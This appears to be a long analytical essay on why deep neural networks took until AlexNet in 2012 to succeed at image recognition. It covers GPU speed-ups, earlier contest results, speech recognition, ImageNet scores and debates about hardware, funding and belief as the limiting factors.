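Bryan Catanzaro, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote a prototype library for training neural networks faster. The company's software team panned it in early 2013, months after AlexNet, according to Air Mail's *The Tech World's Oppenheimer*.

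### Faster training without better results

Researchers started using CUDA for neural networks within about two years of its release. Ian Goodfellow, then a student, and a friend built one of the first CUDA machines at Stanford over a winter break to try out Hinton's work on pretraining, as Goodfellow recounts in insideHPC's *Heroes of Deep Learning* (2017). Raina and his co-authors thank both of them for helping to assemble the team's hardware.

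The Stanford team wanted to pretrain networks much larger than earlier ones, which had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. The main obstacle was moving data between the computer and the graphics card. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but the card spent only 0.5% of that time calculating. So the team kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the training images in large batches.

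The smallest test network trained 12.9 times as fast on a GTX 280 graphics processor as on a dual-core processor, and the largest trained 72.6 times as fast. Training the largest, which had 45 million weights, on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. The graphics processor could train a network of about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks.

The figure of 72.6 makes the card look somewhat better than it was. From the smallest network to the largest, the GPU's time per weight fell by a factor of 1.7, while the ordinary processor's rose by a factor of 3.3. Most of the increase in the speed-up therefore came from the processor doing worse on larger networks. Even the lower figure was a far bigger advantage than the Microsoft teams had found three or four years earlier. But Raina and colleagues measured only speed, not whether a network of 100 million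 weights recognised anything better than a small one, so their results gave sceptics no new reason to want such a large network.

Alex Krizhevsky, who later built AlexNet, trained a convolutional network on a GPU and tested its accuracy. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes the network, which had one convolutional layer of 64 filters, sigmoid units and a final layer that chose among ten classes. He trained it on 60,000 small colour pictures in about 20 minutes. The GPU ran the convolutions 125 to 150 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

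Here too, a good part of the speed-up came from comparing the GPU with a slow CPU program. Convolving 128 pictures with 64 filters takes about 3.2 billion operations. The GPU did this in 13 milliseconds, or about 240 billion operations a second. The CPU program must have run at only about 2 billion a second, on a processor capable of nearly 40 billion.

Three and a half years before AlexNet, its programmer, Krizhevsky, already had a convolutional network running on a GPU. It classified 58% of the test pictures correctly, while his best result with other methods was about 65%. A fast chip was evidently not enough by itself. This network was much shallower than AlexNet and was trained on far fewer pictures, and it did not use rectified units or dropout.

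His report also shows how poorly news of this work spread. He writes that he had found no other GPU program for the kind of convolution he needed, and knew only from LeCun that students at another university claimed a 100-fold speed-up. Yet the Microsoft team had published its program in 2006. At about the time of his report, a group in Bonn was working on the same problem. In *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors* (2010), Scherer, Schulz and Behnke report that CUDA made training about a hundred times as fast. They wanted to use the faster training on high-resolution photographs.

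### The records from Lugano

Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano used the speed of graphics processors to get record results. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether they could simply train a very large plain network on the MNIST digits, and why nobody had published an attempt. Deep networks seemed to do no better than shallow ones because the error signal fades as it passes back through the layers, but perhaps they only needed more training.

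They deliberately used an old-fashioned method, training networks of tanh units with ordinary backpropagation and without convolution or pretraining. The largest network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights. Before each pass through the 60,000 training digits, the program applied new stretches, rotations and bends to all of them, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

Training that network on a GTX 280 took 114.5 hours. The card did the main calculations about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months. The program still reached only about 5% of the card's top speed, because it adjusted the weights after every digit and so had to fetch them all again for the next one.

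The network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The best earlier results were 39 and 40 errors, both from convolutional networks. Cireşan and colleagues call the improvement significant, but a difference of four digits could easily be luck. The experiment does show that a plain network, given enough computing power and distorted training examples, could match methods that had taken years to refine. Cireşan and colleagues conclude that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

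The group then combined several networks into a committee. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), each network learned from digits with a different correction for width or slant, and the committee beat every published result, with about 31 errors in 10,000. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, published the same year, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues moved to convolutional networks trained on labels alone. They reported the best published error rates on two sets of object images, with 2.53% on NORB, which consists of photographed toys, and 19.51% on CIFAR-10.

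In 2011 the group won contests in recognizing handwritten Chinese characters and German traffic signs. On the traffic signs, its committee of convolutional networks got 0.54% of the test pictures wrong, against 1.16% for people and 3.86% for the best entry that did not use a neural network. In the spring of 2012 the group won a contest in tracing cell membranes in pictures of brain tissue. That June, at CVPR, it presented an error rate of 11.2% on CIFAR-10, a large improvement on its figure from the year before.

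Schmidhuber has since argued that his group's work was the turning point. By his count, Cireşan's networks won four contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012, before anyone outside Toronto had heard of AlexNet. He is right that his group trained deep convolutional networks on GPUs and beat other methods in open competition more than a year before AlexNet did. The AlexNet paper cited this work.

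The contests' subjects were probably a bigger obstacle to convincing the field than their size. Characters and traffic signs vary far less than objects in photographs, and researchers already knew that convolutional networks could read characters. A specialist in photographs could therefore accept every one of these results and still expect networks to fail on a photograph of a partly hidden dog. The usual explanation is that the contests were too small, but this is only partly true. The Chinese collection had more than a million characters in 3,755 classes, so it was about as large as ImageNet's contest set and had more classes.

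CIFAR-10 contains photographs of dogs, but they are tiny, and the Lugano group's striking result on the dataset appeared only about four months before AlexNet was announced. Photograph specialists had little time to respond to it. The Lugano results therefore show who was first, but they do not explain why the field changed its mind. They do show that someone began to take the available gain on small pictures about three years after CUDA made it practical.

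### Speech, where the recordings already existed

Speech recognition is a useful comparison because its researchers did not have to wait for a dataset like ImageNet. Laboratories had been collecting recordings with written transcripts since the early 1990s, and research groups at large companies competed on standard tests. If a lack of labelled examples had been the only obstacle to using neural networks on photographs, speech researchers should have been able to use them successfully sooner.

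In 2009 Hinton's group in Toronto used CUDA to train a deep network for speech recognition. The system combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model, as hybrid systems had in the 1990s, but its network had more layers, and the group had pretrained them. On TIMIT, a standard set of sentences read aloud, it got 23.0% of the speech sounds wrong, slightly fewer than the 24.4% for the best earlier system.

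That is a modest improvement on a small test, but the quality of the results surprised Hinton. According to Understanding AI, he told an audience of about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

Students from Toronto took the method to companies, which had far more speech to train on. In 2012 researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint survey, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, with these comparisons:

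| Company and task | Hours of training speech | Errors, older system | Errors, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Microsoft, spoken web searches | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| IBM, broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Google, YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google, speech typed by phones | 5,870 | 16.0% (trained on more speech) | 12.3% |

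The errors are wrong words, except in the web searches, where they are sentences with any mistake. The networks made 7% to 32% fewer errors than the older systems. The largest improvement was on telephone conversations, where a network trained on 309 hours of speech matched the 18.6% error rate that an older system had needed about 2,000 hours to reach.

Companies adopted the method within about three years of the Toronto result. In 2012 Microsoft put a deep network into its service for searching the speech in audio and video, and Google put one into voice search on Android phones. Nobody had to settle whether neural networks were respectable first, because a company could run old and new systems on the same recordings and count the mistakes.

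### How long the computing went unused

Dean's experience suggests that the gain wasn't available in 1990. As an undergraduate that year, he wrote a thesis on training a network with 64 processors at once, convinced that networks only needed more computing power. Dean later judged that they needed about a million times more, and computers that powerful arrived in about 2008.

Computing prices lead to nearly the same answer. With computing per dollar growing tenfold every four years, a dollar bought about 30,000 times as much in 2008 as in 1990. By the estimates for AlexNet, using a GPU in 2008 made computing about another 45 times cheaper, for a combined factor of 1.4 million. He believed in neural networks and acted on that belief, but he failed because the computers were too slow.

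The idle period was therefore short for a small laboratory. CUDA became available in 2007, and within about three years groups in Stanford, Toronto, Bonn and Lugano had written fast programs for it. The speech result came two years after CUDA's release, and the digit record came after three. The contest's set of photographs became available only in 2010, about two years before AlexNet.

For a large company working on speech, the period may have been a good deal longer. Microsoft's network for telephone conversations had about 45 million weights. Its 309 hours of speech contain 111 million slices of a hundredth of a second. Training takes about six operations per weight for each slice, so one pass costs

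6 × 45 million × 111 million ≈ 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

A dozen passes would take 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, slightly less than training AlexNet took. In 2003, a cheap cluster that could do this in a month would have cost about $40,000.

That price is too low, because this network has no small shared filters, which makes it harder than AlexNet to divide among machines. The machines would have had to exchange 180 megabytes of slopes after every batch, so the buyer would have needed much better wiring between them. At System X's price per unit of speed, the whole system would have cost a little over $200,000. Completing a hundred trial runs in two years would have required a system about four times as fast, at a cost of roughly $850,000.

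IBM or Microsoft could have paid that in 2003, and the recordings already existed. A large company also didn't have to wait for GPUs. Around 2011 Google trained a network on YouTube frames with 2,000 ordinary processors, and 12 GPUs could later do the same work, according to *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, published by NVIDIA, which sells GPUs.

By these figures, a large company could have had the computing and data for the speech gain about six years before Toronto's result and eight before Microsoft's. It is less certain that it would have had the method. Pretraining dates from 2006, and nobody knew in 2003 that it matters less when there are many labelled examples. A manager at IBM would have had to spend close to a million dollars on much larger versions of a hybrid design that a minority of researchers had pursued for a decade without a breakthrough.

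## AlexNet and the rush that followed

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton did not need a large budget to train AlexNet. They used two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each, and the ImageNet contest's organisers gave the pictures to every team that registered. In October 2012 they beat the best rival by almost ten percentage points. By the end of 2013 nearly every team in the contest was using a similar network.

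### Eight layers on two cards

AlexNet takes in a colour picture 224 pixels square. Training turned the 96 filters of its first layer into detectors for edges, stripes and blobs of colour. Four more convolutional layers, with 256, 384, 384 and 256 smaller filters, respond to combinations of the patterns from the layer before. Pooling after the first, second and fifth layers shrinks the filters' output maps, leaving 256 maps of 6 by 6 values. Three fully connected layers turn these 9,216 numbers into a probability for each of 1,000 categories.

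In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input, so these last three layers hold nearly all of the network's 60 million weights. The first of them has 9,216 inputs and 4,096 units, and therefore about 38 million weights.

Krizhevsky and colleagues split the filters and units evenly between two cards, because one card had only 3 gigabytes of memory. The third convolutional layer and the fully connected layers take input from both cards, while the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers use only the maps on their own card. This restriction reduced traffic between the cards and halved the size of the filters in those three layers. A filter in the second layer, for example, covers 48 maps instead of 96. In every run, the first-layer filters on one card were mostly insensitive to colour, while those on the other mostly responded to it.

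The old complaint that neural networks needed constant attention still had some truth in it when AlexNet was trained. The team started with a step size of 0.01 and manually divided it by ten whenever the error on a separate set of pictures stopped falling, which happened three times.

### What each part was worth

The team tested several parts of the network by removing them one at a time and measuring top-1 error. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the error by about 2 percentage points, although each holds at most about 1.5% of the weights. Krizhevsky and his co-authors took this as evidence that depth matters. But each of these layers accounts for between 15% and 31% of the network's arithmetic, so the higher error could be due to less computation rather than less depth.

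Using two graphics cards allowed twice as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, which lowered the error by 1.7 percentage points compared with a network on one card. Averaging the network's answers for ten views of each test picture (the four corners, the centre and the mirror images of all five) lowered it by another 1.5 points. Response normalisation, shifted colours and overlapping pooling together reduced it by a little under 3 points.

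On the pictures from the 2010 contest, AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5%, against 45.7% for the best earlier method. The effects above sum to about 8 points, nearly the whole of that lead, but this is only a rough guide because such effects rarely add up exactly. A network without dropout had also failed to beat the older methods on the same pictures. It seems that a team with convolution, backpropagation and the pictures, but only some of the refinements, would have had a small lead or none.

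### The contest scores

The contest ranked teams by top-5 error. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the organisers' own history of the contest up to 2014, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds the winning score for 2015. The table leaves out entries that used extra training pictures.

| Year | Best network | Best entry with an older method | Errors compared with the previous year's winner |
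|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | none | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | none | 25.8% | 9% fewer |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% | 36% fewer |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 22.4% | 29% fewer |
| 2014 | 6.7% | | 43% fewer |
| 2015 | 3.57% | | 46% fewer |

Accounts of the 2012 contest give AlexNet's error as either 15.3% or 16.4%, and ImageNet's official results list both. A single network had an error of 18.2%. For the 16.4% entry, the team trained five similar networks on the supplied pictures and averaged their answers. Averaging helps because networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes. For the 15.3% entry, the team added two more networks that it had first trained on all of ImageNet, then 15 million pictures.

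The 16.4% figure is the fairer comparison with the other teams, because the strongest of them also used only the supplied pictures and combined several classifiers. It required training five networks instead of one, which would have taken about four weeks on two graphics cards and around 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had an error rate of 26.2%. Like most of its rivals, ISI processed each picture in stages. A hand-designed procedure first described small patches of the picture, for example by the directions in which the brightness changed. A long list of numbers called a Fisher vector then recorded how these patches differed from a statistical model of typical patches. Finally, a linear classifier for each category scored the list. ISI used four kinds of patch description and added up the weighted scores.

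In this method, only the last stage learned from labels. Progress therefore depended on people designing better descriptions, as Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* points out. AlexNet's training adjusted every stage, including the first, which took pixels as input.

By 2012, refinements were improving the older methods very little. The three best teams without a neural network finished within one point of each other, and Oxford's most elaborate version improved on its plain one by 0.3 points. More computing did help the older methods. Xerox and the French institute INRIA had an error of 33.4% when they described each picture with about 64,000 numbers, and 27.1% when they used about a million.

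Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a network on a much larger part of ImageNet, with 8.9 million pictures in 10,184 categories. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published result. This 20-point lead was larger than the one in the 2012 contest, but the rival was weaker. The researchers behind the published result finished eight points behind ISI in that contest.

### Why specialists in photographs believed it

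Researchers working on photo recognition could dismiss the Lugano group's wins on characters, traffic signs and tiny pictures, but AlexNet won on their own problem, classifying full-size photographs into 1,000 categories.

The contest's rules also removed several common reasons to doubt the results. According to ImageNet (2012), the organisers released the training pictures on 16 June 2012 and the test pictures on 10 July, and accepted entries until 30 September. They kept the labels of the 100,000 test pictures to themselves, so a team could not keep adjusting its program until it happened to do well on the test, as researchers can when they have the answers.

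AlexNet's margin over ISI, about 9,750 pictures, was too large to be explained by chance. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much each score might vary with a different sample of test pictures. At 99.9% confidence, AlexNet's error was between 16.0% and 16.8%, and ISI's was between 25.7% and 26.7%. By comparison, the Lugano group's 2010 record for recognizing digits beat the previous record by four digits out of 10,000.

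In ImageNet's analysis of the results, AlexNet beat ISI in nearly every category. It also won a second task, which required drawing a box around the object, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for Oxford.

The quality of AlexNet's competitors probably mattered as much as the contest's rules. Researchers who compare their new method with an older one may run the older one badly, as happened with some of the early claims about GPU speed-ups. In this contest, the competitors had spent years on the older methods. Xerox, which won in 2011, had been working on the contest's pictures since 2010. If Fisher vectors could have come close to 16%, these teams were the most likely to have shown it.

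Sceptics could also run the program themselves, because Krizhevsky and his co-authors published their GPU code. In 2013 a group at Berkeley entered its own version of AlexNet in the contest, where a single network had an error of 19.2%. This was a point worse than the original, which the group attributed to leaving out the colour shifts, according to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*.

The design alone did not guarantee a good score, evidently because some of the skill in training networks was not in the paper or the code. A team from Beijing and the telephone company Orange entered a network with the same numbers of convolutional and fully connected layers, trained for a week on one GPU, and got an error rate of 25.2%. The Tokyo laboratory, still using Fisher vectors, got 24.4%.

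Krizhevsky presented the result at a workshop in Florence on 12 October 2012. Afterwards LeCun stood up and said "This is proof", according to Understanding AI, which draws on Cade Metz's book. LeCun had believed in convolutional networks for more than twenty years, so his reaction is weak evidence of how the doubters felt. *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They're Seeing*, from the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, reports that Rob Fergus of New York University later told an audience the drop in error was "a big surprise", but he too was training networks by then.

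The teams that lost to AlexNet provide better evidence. Oxford's group entered the 2012 competition with Fisher vectors. In 2013 its error was 23.1% with layers of Fisher vectors, 17.7% with a convolutional network and 15.2% with the two combined. In 2014 it came second, using networks of up to 19 layers, with an error of 7.3%.

### How quickly others followed

One of the six teams in the 2012 classification contest used a neural network. In 2013, it seems that 16 of 18 did, although a few described their entries too briefly to be certain. The clear exceptions were the Tokyo laboratory and a two-person team that included a high-school student and had an error of 82%. The contest as a whole grew from 21 teams in its first three years together to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014, when almost all of them used convolutional networks.

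Other groups followed quickly, partly because a laboratory could try the new method for a few hundred dollars without giving up the old one. The 2013 winner, a new company called Clarifai, trained each of its networks for ten days on a single GPU. IBM's team also finished its training in ten days on one card.

The table counts the months from the workshop in Florence.

| Step | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
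| Google buys Hinton's company | March 2013 | 5 |
| Most contest teams use networks | end of 2013 | 14 |
| Facebook hires LeCun to run its new laboratory | December 2013 | 14 |
| News that Google is buying DeepMind | January 2014 | 15 |
| Winning error reaches 6.7% | August 2014 | 22 |
| A network makes fewer errors than a trained person | February 2015 | 28 |

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up their company in 2012. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced the sale without giving the price, which Understanding AI puts at $44 million, about 44,000 times the price of the two graphics cards. Google was paying mainly for three people who knew how to make such networks work, since anyone could download the code. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between Google and the university. Peter Norvig,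 Google's director of research, told MIT Technology Review that Google had offered Hinton the chance to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's".

Other companies soon sought the same kind of people. Braun (2014) lists Facebook's appointment of LeCun, announced at the NIPS conference, and a new Amazon laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, January 2014) reported that Google was paying more than $500 million for DeepMind, a London company. By 2015 the largest technology companies were spending about $8.5 billion a year on AI deals, according to an Economist article reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *Million-Dollar Babies*.

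AlexNet was not the only cause of all this. Microsoft and Google had put deep networks into their speech products in 2012, before the contest closed. An article quoted in slides from Microsoft (2014) describes Facebook as following those two companies, and mentions speech and translation as well as pictures. DeepMind was best known for programs that learned to play video games. The contest entries are therefore the clearest measure of AlexNet's own influence, and the company deals show how quickly companies invested once several results favored deep networks.

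Spending on GPUs is harder to measure. NVIDIA (2015), which sold them, says they were widely used in the contest after 2012 and names several winners from 2013 and 2014 that trained on them. The company had refused Hinton a free card in 2009, but in July 2014 it was supplying computing to contest teams, according to ImageNet (2014), and in 2015 it and IBM lent teams whole servers. Investors valued Nvidia at less than $10 billion in 2012 and more than $3 trillion twelve years later, according to Understanding AI. Most of that rise came long after the first rush. During that rush, a typical contest team needed only a card or two.

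Five untrained volunteers took the ImageNet test with no time limit for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). They got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right, with a median of 81%. The 2011 winner got about 74% right, matching the lowest-scoring volunteer, and AlexNet got about 84%. Five people is a small sample, and the standard for a trained person, an error of 5.1%, comes from a single annotator who had learned many of the categories and labelled 1,500 pictures. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft first beat that figure in February 2015, with an error of 4.94%, and later that year they won the contest with ResNet, a network with 152 layers.

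### How many years of progress the jump equals

AI Impacts has also expressed the jump in years. Its page AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three answers, 3, 4 and 6 years, and concludes that none of them exceeds 10. The calculation starts from the scores of 2010 and 2011. The best error fell from 28.2% to 25.8%, or by 2.4 points. Another year at the same rate would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4% was 7.0 points lower, and

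7.0 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2.9 years.

This scale treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain. On that assumption, the error would have reached zero in about 2022 and then turned negative. AI Impacts considers two other scales more plausible. The logarithm of the error treats equal proportional cuts as equal progress, so a fall from 20% to 10% counts the same as one from 2% to 1%. The other scale, 1 divided by the error, gives the number of pictures per mistake, which was 3.55 in 2010, 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 for AlexNet.

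The same calculation on all three scales gives these results, with a last column for the entry that used extra training pictures:

| Scale | Progress from 2010 to 2011 | Prediction for 2012 | Jump at 16.4% | Jump at 15.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.4 points less | 23.4% | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Logarithm of error | 8.5% fewer errors | 23.6% | 4.1 years | 4.9 years |
| Reciprocal of error | 0.33 more pictures per mistake | 23.8% | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |

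The scales give nearly the same prediction for 2012, but they differ on how long the older methods would then have needed to reach 16.4%. If the error falls by 2.4 points a year, they would have needed three more years. If each year removes 8.5% of the remaining errors, the yearly drop shrinks as the error falls, and they would have needed four. On the reciprocal scale, the yearly drop shrinks even faster.

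Two data points can't show which scale fits, because any two points lie on a straight line on every scale. AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls the shape of the trend "entirely ambiguous". More data would normally show which scale fits, because progress would follow a straight line on one of them.

The rate itself is also very uncertain because it comes from only two years of scores. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the first contest and the second, and changed 90 more in 2012. If the new categories in 2011 made the test one point easier, the comparable score for that year would be 26.8%, and AlexNet's jump would equal 6 to 12 years of progress, depending on the scale. If they made it one point harder, the comparable score would be 24.8% and the jump would equal 1.5 to 3 years. A one-point error in a single score can therefore push the estimate past AI Impacts'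 ten-year threshold.

The rate of improvement also depends on which teams happened to enter. In 2010 a team led by the Japanese company NEC won with an error of 28.2%, and Xerox came second with 33.6%. If NEC's team had not entered, the best error would have fallen by 7.8 points by 2011. The prediction for 2012 would then have been 18.0%, and AlexNet would have been about two months ahead of schedule.

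Comparing 2012 with 2013 avoids the changes of category, because the organisers used the same test from 2012 to 2014. The best older method had an error of 26.2% in 2012. In 2013 a team from Singapore, which also entered networks, reached 22.4% with what it called a traditional framework. At that rate the older methods would have needed between 2.6 and 3.5 years to get from 26.2% to AlexNet's score, again depending on the scale. This favours the lower end of AI Impacts' range, but the rate comes from a single year in which far more teams were competing.

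Progress also sped up after AlexNet, which any single number of years leaves out. The winning team made 9% fewer errors in 2011 than the previous year's winner, and between 29% and 46% fewer in each of the three years after AlexNet. More training pictures cannot explain this, since the contest's training set stayed the same and Clarifai gained only half a percentage point in 2013 from adding others. At the 2011 rate, the winning error would have reached ResNet's 3.57% in about 2033, though that rate is shaky because it comes from a single year's change.

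## Whether the gains could have been recognised, and what that means for the efficient-market argument

After October 2012 it was clear that neural networks could recognise photographs. A funder who wanted that result earlier would have had to pay for labelled images, computers and many failed experiments, with little more evidence than the networks' success at reading digits. Strictly speaking, a gain was left untaken only if someone could have recognised it from the evidence at the time. People who have tried to explain the delay disagree about whether anyone could have.

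### A method that loses until computing is cheap

gwern explains the delay as a trap, in which a general method's poor results on weak computers drive away the researchers who could have improved it. An invented example shows how badly such results can mislead. Suppose a narrow method starts with an error of 20% and sheds a tenth of its errors with every tenfold increase in computing. A general method starts at 60% and sheds four tenths.

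| Computing used | Error of the narrow method | Error of the general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 36% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 21.6% |
| 1,000 | 14.6% | 13.0% |

The general method does better only after a roughly 500-fold increase in computing. If the price of computing falls tenfold every four years, someone with a fixed budget will see it do worse for almost eleven years.

Supporters of the general method have no good way to argue back in the meantime. Gwern writes that they could point to the brain, but most neural networks were caricatures of it, and machines need not copy nature, just as planes don't flap their wings. They could also point to the faster computers of 2010 or 2030, but that sounded like wishful thinking. More ideas would not have helped. Residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, first appeared in the 1980s but had no effect until researchers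 reinvented them in 2015.

The best objection is that the general method improves faster from the first row of the table, so anyone who ran both methods at two small sizes could have noticed this. Researchers can also test techniques on a small scale. Krizhevsky and his co-authors compared rectified units with tanh on tiny pictures, and the Montreal group did so on 50,000 digits. So gwern goes too far in saying that people could find the right techniques only by running failed prototypes on supercomputers. Small tests would have missed some of the benefit, though, since dropout helps most in large layers.

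Companies also spent money on neural networks throughout the years of neglect. AT&T, NCR and Microsoft did so because the networks read handwriting well, and each company could have tried a slightly harder problem next.

### Hardware as the binding limit

MIT FutureTech blames hardware for the delay and argues that the ideas came early. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that statistics can predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it. Rosenblatt was discussing deep networks by 1962, and several people found early versions of backpropagation before it became widely used in the 1980s.

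On this view, cheaper computing would also have brought the missing ideas and data. Impressive results would have shown which directions were promising and attracted researchers and investors. Today's huge text collections depend on the internet, which depends on cheap computers in ordinary homes.

To show how far hardware had to come, the group estimates the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the scale of a recent language model. On ENIAC, the American army's computer of 1946, the run would cost about $9 × 10^21, some 70 million times the world's current yearly output. It would cost $12 billion on 2012 hardware and about $105 million on 2026 hardware.

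These prices imply a fall of roughly 700 billion-fold between 1946 and 2012. MIT FutureTech gives 719 trillion-fold, apparently by mistake, and concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment over those years. With the corrected figure, it grew less than twice as much.

The group's measure of investment is also doubtful. It uses growth of 1.5-fold a year, about the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for training compute, which rises when chips get cheaper even if nobody spends more. Over sixty-six years, that rate gives growth of about 420 billion-fold, so cheaper hardware accounts for all of it and spending per run did not grow.

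This correction supports the claim that progress before 2012 came from better hardware, but it also shows that hardware wasn't the only limit. Spending started to grow about threefold a year after 2010, and the chips would have allowed that growth to start a few years earlier. The gap in the ENIAC comparison is overwhelming because the comparison uses a modern language model. AlexNet needed about a 200-millionth as much computing, and a company could have afforded to train it by 2003. Hardware explains very well why nobody built AlexNet in 1990, but it is a much weaker explanation for why nobody had built it by 2005.

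### Parts that other people paid for

*Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, an essay by Karpathy, treats shared software and chips as equally important. He compares the thousands of small improvements behind AlexNet to dark matter because histories of invention rarely mention them. A reader's reply draws a parallel with James Watt's improved steam engine, which lost pressure because its pistons fitted badly. Watt could not have solved this by thinking harder about steam, and the solution came when John Wilkinson applied a technique he had developed for boring cannon.

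AlexNet's developers depended on other people's work in the same way. Game players paid for the graphics cards, Nvidia's shareholders paid for CUDA, and Amazon built Mechanical Turk for its own reasons. A vision laboratory could not have commissioned any of these. Karpathy finds it hard to name any one thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, beyond supporting the large organisations that improve everyone's tools.

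Money could have replaced most of these parts, though. A team in 2003 could have bought ordinary processors, hired a programmer to make up for the lack of CUDA, and paid temporary staff to do the labelling. These substitutes would have been clumsy but would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not billions. In Karpathy's own experiment with the 1989 digit reader, later methods removed about 60% of its errors on the same digits, with about four times as much training. Part of the gain therefore came from knowing what to try, which also counts against his argument.

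### A shortage of belief

If money could have replaced the missing parts, the real limit may have been that nobody with money believed in the result. In 2003, a hundred trial runs, the labels, and two or three programmers for two years would have cost between $1 million and $3 million. Ten years later, Google paid a reported $44 million for Hinton's company. With a payoff of that size, a $2 million project breaks even if its chance of success is one in 22. Even gwern accepts that successful prototypes on existing supercomputers would have justified the investment.

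Few people could have made that bet, because few believed in deep learning (the training of networks with many layers). A reader on the website Latent Space quotes gwern as writing that everyone who genuinely believed in it in 2010 would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room.

The calculation is flawed because it starts from the method that won. A funder in 2003 would have had to choose among many neglected methods, each with its own devoted supporters. If twenty of them had looked equally promising and each had needed $2 million for a proper test, finding the right one could have cost $40 million, nearly as much as Google eventually paid. That payment was uncertain too, since Google made it only after the contest result and the successes in speech recognition.

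Early believers in neural networks had also done badly. The 64 processors Jeff Dean used in 1990 were far too slow, and the companies that built neural-network chips gave up on them. A funder who knew this history had reason to be careful.

The best explanation depends on the year, because at some point between 1993 and 2003 knowledge of what would work became scarcer than computing. If someone had sent the AlexNet paper back to 1993, it would have been of little use, since a machine able to train the network in a month would have cost about $190 million. By 2003 such a machine cost about $53,000 and a company could have paid for the labels, so the paper would have been very valuable. Two modern graphics cards sent to 2003 without the paper would have helped less. Their owners would still have needed a labelled collection of images and perhaps a hundred experiments, and they would have had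 to believe the experiments were worth doing before starting them.

### What a funder knew in 1995 and in 2005

In 1995, the one strong result a funder could see was that neural networks could read handwritten digits. American banks were about a year from using them to read cheques. Nobody had a comparable result on photographs, or a large enough set of labelled photographs to produce one.

Widrow and Lehr wrote in 1990 that slow computers kept networks small. They did not say how much more computing power was needed, which a funder would have had to know. Dean later estimated that it was about a million times more. A funder who gave a neural network laboratory twice, or even a hundred times, as much computing power in 1995 would probably have got better digit readers.

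By 2005 the case for neural networks had improved. Microsoft's researchers had beaten support vector machines at recognising digits in 2003 with a simple network, and by 2005 their colleagues had trained a network on a graphics card that cost a few hundred dollars. CIFAR had begun to support Hinton's group. But the card was only 1.5 times as fast as a well-programmed processor. In speech recognition, hybrid systems had gone a decade without a breakthrough, and the standard collection of photographs had only about 90 examples of each object. This evidence might have justified a gamble on networks, but it could not have supported a forecast that they would cut errors in classifying photographs by a third.

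Neural networks were a better bet in speech recognition, because a large company already owned the recordings and would at least have found out quickly if the attempt had failed.

People were slow to recognise the gain even after 2012. Gwern followed the field closely after AlexNet but became convinced only gradually, through years of reading papers. In *2019 News*, Gwern was still adding up the evidence and wrote that the case for very large networks of simple units looked stronger every year.

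### Moravec's forecast and the missing graph

Forecasts based on the falling price of computing did point to roughly the right years. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this trend to predict when machines could do as much calculation as animal brains of various sizes. According to Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, such estimates put cheap enough computing for tiny, insect-level prototypes in the 2010s.

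The same reasoning works well for AlexNet. A machine that could train it in a month cost about $11 million in 1998. If prices fall tenfold every four years, that machine would cost $10,000 in around 2010. The close match is partly luck, because the 1998 price may be several times too high and nobody in 1998 knew how much computing the network would need.

But a funder who believed Moravec's forecast in 1998 had good reason to wait, because the same machine would cost about a thousandth as much twelve years later and a competitor who bought one early would gain little. The forecast was also about computing in general, so it gave no reason to expect that neural networks in particular would make good use of it.

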